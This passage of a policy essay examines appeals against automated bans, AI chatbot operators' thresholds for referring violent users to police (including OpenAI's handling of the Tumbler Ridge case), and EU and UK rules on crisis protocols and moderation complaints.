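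The Board's central principle is that an appeal is ineffective if it sends the same information through the same automated process. Suppose 1,000 wrongly banned users appeal. Software that always gives the same answer to the same input will restore none of their accounts, while a reviewer who judges each case afresh and is right 90% of the time will restore about 900.

Even a second automated review can be worthwhile if it includes new information. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons, and suggests labels such as "it's satire" or "it's news reporting" that connect their appeal to an exception in the rules. A user whose account was hacked could say so, which might be impossible to detect from the posts. To write a useful appeal, people also need to know which rule they broke and whether software made the decision, and they need to be able to see this information even after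 losing the account.

The Board accepts AI in appeals but asks platforms to give priority to human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation leads to a ban. If a platform uses the software's own uncertainty to identify edge cases, it will miss the users the software has misjudged with high confidence. For permanent bans, it is safer for a person to decide every appeal. Where there are too many appeals for that, people can decide a random sample of the ones the software would reject, which at least lets the platform estimate how often those rejections would be wrong.

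The harsher the penalty, the more depends on the appeal. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules and only blocks them from broadcasting live for a time. Accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers can't broadcast live anyway. Meta had imposed this block ten times on the user in this case, but it didn't stop him posting pictures. The Board suggests a read-only period, during which a user can't post. An innocent user would lose much less from a week of read-only access than from a permanent ban, and a reviewer would have time to look at the case.

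Speed matters too, and Meta accepted this when it promised to review presidential campaigns' ad accounts in Brazil within two hours. Because this was a pilot case, the Board offered its principles as guidance for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

### When someone's life may be at risk

The same decision describes a serious failure to protect the journalist. Meta didn't promptly review either picture with the bullseye. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed the matter to internal teams. The first review removed only a post with a sexual insult. After a second complaint, Meta identified the threats and banned the account. The Board pointed out that a user without such contacts could not have made the company act.

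Anyone whose life is threatened needs a way to reach a specialist, regardless of whom they know. The Board proposes dedicated channels for people at high risk, such as journalists and human-rights defenders, and a program for companies to share information about credible threats. The journalist had already referred this user to the police, which is the only reason Meta didn't.

An AI chat service has a harder problem because the intended victim of a planned attack described to a chatbot can't see or report the conversation. The company has to notice the threat by itself and decide whether to tell anyone.

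In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers banned it for breaking the company's rules on violence. They considered telling the police but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that their threshold required. The user later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave this account in a February 26 letter to Canadian ministers.

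After the ban, the person kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting banned users missed. OpenAI found the account after the authorities released the attacker's name. A ban stops one account from misusing the service, but it doesn't by itself protect a possible victim. Reviewers therefore have to decide separately whether to ban someone and whether to warn anyone.

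O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary also wrote that the company would now refer the account to the police, but this is hard to test because the company already knew about the shooting when it said so. It would be better to give reviewers the June 2025 conversations, mixed with similar ones from people who harmed nobody, and count how many of each they would refer.

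The threshold that OpenAI published in April is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its earlier post, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, required "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps that lead to a referral:

1. Software flags a conversation or account.
2. Trained reviewers read it in context, including surrounding conversations and patterns over time.
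3. Cases that suggest serious harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the case meets the threshold, OpenAI notifies the police.

For people at risk of harming themselves, the earlier post ruled out police referrals for privacy reasons. ChatGPT directs them to crisis services instead.

The cost rule for posts is a poor guide to setting this threshold. Suppose missing a real plan is 1,000 times as bad as reporting an innocent person. Under the rule, reviewers would then make a referral whenever the chance of a real plan was above about 0.1%. Near that limit, about 999 of every 1,000 people referred would be innocent, and the police would soon struggle to pick out the real plan. A referral is worth making only if the police can do something useful with it, which is a good reason to require reviewers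 to find specific evidence.

From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times, or about twice a day. But the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number therefore doesn't show whether the threshold for referral is too high or too low.

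A referral should include both sides of the conversation. In one case that OpenAI cited, the Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in detention and was then released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, they couldn't tell whether he was answering the chatbot's questions or taking part in a story it was helping to write.

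OpenAI is also adding milder measures. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These measures are easy to reverse, so they suit automation better than a ban or a call to the police. But they can also cut off a novelist, or a frightened person looking for help, and OpenAI hasn't published how often either happens.

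British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for not alerting the authorities before the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to promptly inform the authorities if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. A suspicion is a lower bar than an imminent and credible risk. Article 18 covers information that users store with a service, but it is less clear how far it applies to chatbot conversations.

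### Crisis protocols

A crisis protocol is a written plan for an event that affects much of a platform at once, unlike a referral, which deals with one dangerous person. The clearest official description comes from the United Kingdom, where Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act.

Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation with a serious threat to public safety in the UK. It must also be highly likely that a significant increase in certain illegal or harmful content led to the situation or will result from it. A local crisis can qualify, and so can an event abroad if it creates a serious threat in the UK.

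Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026) set out what the plan should contain. The platform chooses indicators of a crisis, monitors them regularly and keeps them up to date. It names a response team that includes sufficiently senior people from the relevant departments, and prepares the systems they will use. When it determines that a crisis is happening or likely, it deploys the team and systems as soon as reasonably practicable. Large platforms should also open a dedicated channel for the police. Facebook learned about the Christchurch attacker's video from the police, so such a channel could save minutes.

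After the crisis, or 90 days after it began, whichever comes first, the platform should record its main decisions and assess whether the plan worked. It doesn't have to publish the plan or the assessment, but Ofcom can demand to see the assessment.

The measures apply to large services with at least a medium risk of terrorism, hate, threats and abuse, or foreign interference, and to smaller ones with a high risk. The government put the draft before Parliament in June 2026, with 40 days for either house to reject it. Platforms don't have to adopt measures from Ofcom's codes, but the law treats platforms that adopt them as having complied with the related legal duties.

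This outline is sensible, but it addresses surges in harmful content rather than in moderation mistakes. If software began removing harmless posts about a protest, illegal content wouldn't increase, so the event wouldn't meet the definition of a crisis. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom acknowledged that moderation mistakes might increase during a crisis but still found the measures proportionate. The draft lists existing measures on moderation and complaints as safeguards for free expression, but it doesn't limit how long a platform may keep an emergency threshold. A 90-day assessment wouldn't yet have been due when the Oversight Board criticized Meta's response in December 2023.

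Article 36 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission order very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their role in a crisis, take proportionate measures and report on them. The platform chooses the measures. The Commission acts on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. An order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

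Under Article 48, the Commission can also encourage platforms to draw up voluntary crisis protocols together. These should state how a crisis begins and ends, include safeguards for fundamental rights and require a public report afterwards. Such a report would have been useful in 2023, when the Oversight Board couldn't tell whether Meta was following its crisis protocol or improvising. But platforms can decline to join a protocol, and Article 36 has no effect until the Commission acts, which may be after the first and most dangerous days.

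### Error rates and complaints in EU and UK law

The Digital Services Act has more specific rules for ordinary times. Besides the accuracy indicators mentioned earlier, Article 15 requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. Under Article 42, very large platforms must report every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. That breakdown could reveal failures in smaller languages that a global average hides.

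But the Act does not define accuracy, an omission Wei and colleagues objected to. The common templates the Commission adopted in November 2024 make the reports easier to compare, although the figures still depend on how each company samples and labels its decisions. A half-yearly figure would also hide a fault as brief as Meta's bug in late 2025.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a removal, a suspension or another restriction. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not only by automated means. This seems to rule out letting software alone confirm its own decisions on appeal, but the Act doesn't say how closely the staff must supervise. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each complaint can decide 120 in an hour. If software rejects 2,000 in that hour and the reviewer glances at a summary, the platform might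 call this supervision, even though a person considered hardly any of the complaints. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the rules on complaints, because users appeared unable to give explanations or evidence with their appeals. The Oversight Board's principle on written reasons addresses the same weakness. A preliminary finding is not a final ruling, and the company can respond to it. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other duties, including advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

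The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to run a complaints procedure that is easy to use and leads to appropriate action. Users can complain if a platform removes their posts or restricts their accounts because it judged their content illegal. The Act doesn't expressly require a person to decide these complaints, so it offers less protection than Article 20 against appeals decided only by software. Ofcom's early fines dealt with other problems. In October 2025, for example, it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information.

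Mistaken matches and wrongful bans may soon matter more in the UK. In its *Statement* (2026), published on November 16, Ofcom decided to recommend matching banks for terrorism content, wider use of them for child sexual abuse material, and bans for users who share that material. These measures still have to go through Parliament. They address serious crimes, and matching is one of the best tools against known images. But a platform that adopts them will need to find mistaken entries quickly and make sure that a ban ends when a reviewer clears the user.
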